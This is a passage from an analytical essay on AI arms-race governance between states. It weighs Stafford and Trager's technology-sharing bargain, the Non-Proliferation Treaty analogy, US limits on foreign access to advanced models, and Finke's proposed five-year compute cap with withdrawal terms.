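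Stafford and Trager then let the laggard research in secret, with no monitoring by the leader. The laggard cannot make full use of its secret discoveries without exposing itself, and an accident would also reveal them. For some parameter values the laggard would still cheat, so the leader refuses the bargain. For other values the bargain holds without verification, for instance if transformative AI is likely to take many periods or if accidents are common or damaging. Paying the laggard to hold back can fail where sharing works, because the gap keeps growing until the leader has no reason to keep paying.

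However, the bargain differs greatly from a mutual red line, because only the laggard gives anything up, while the leader goes on to build transformative AI. If the United States were the leader, China would have to accept second place in return for older American technology. The model does not test a mutual ban, which would need both states to give up forbidden runs and share safer technology. The bargain also does not affect premises 2 and 3, and it weakens premise 4 only if a cheater would lose more than its chance of winning is worth.

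Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and only nine have done so. However, the states that made this promise also accept inspectors, so the treaty does not show that sharing technology works without verification. Sharing can also backfire. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb, although one of the same studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

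The United States has so far moved away from sharing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and a more heavily safeguarded version called Fable. It later lifted the controls on Fable, but in July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Safety methods, which Stafford and Trager count as technology, might be easier to share than models. But on their own they probably would not be valuable enough to persuade China to give up a race it thought it could win.

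### Agreed terms for ending the limit

Finke studied how existing treaties end and found none that set a specific condition for ending the agreement once it had served its purpose. Most exit terms cover states that want to leave early. For AI, Finke proposes a five-year limit on training computation. During that time, a new organisation would suggest conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A state could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

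A legal right to withdraw gives a worried government an alternative to building in secret. The government can state its reasons, leave, and build openly, so its rival will at least know what it is doing. This weakens premise 5, and a fixed term makes the promise less risky to sign. But a right to withdraw does not help a government detect cheating, and withdrawal may come too late to prevent the loss in premise 4.

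Finke chose a notice period of four months partly because that was the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre. He was thinking of a country outside the agreement that had begun to catch up. That period would be much less suitable if another signatory were already cheating. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days. A cheater that started such a run on the day its rival gave notice would be more than 80 per cent finished before the rival could lawfully begin. It could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the first day. A shorter notice period would protect the honest state better but give the two governments less time to settle the dispute.

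Withdrawal can also start a new dispute about compliance. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation. A fixed end date avoids that problem, but Finke warns that developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the remaining time preparing to expand. New data centres and growing stocks of chips in the final year could look to a rival's analysts much like preparations to cheat.
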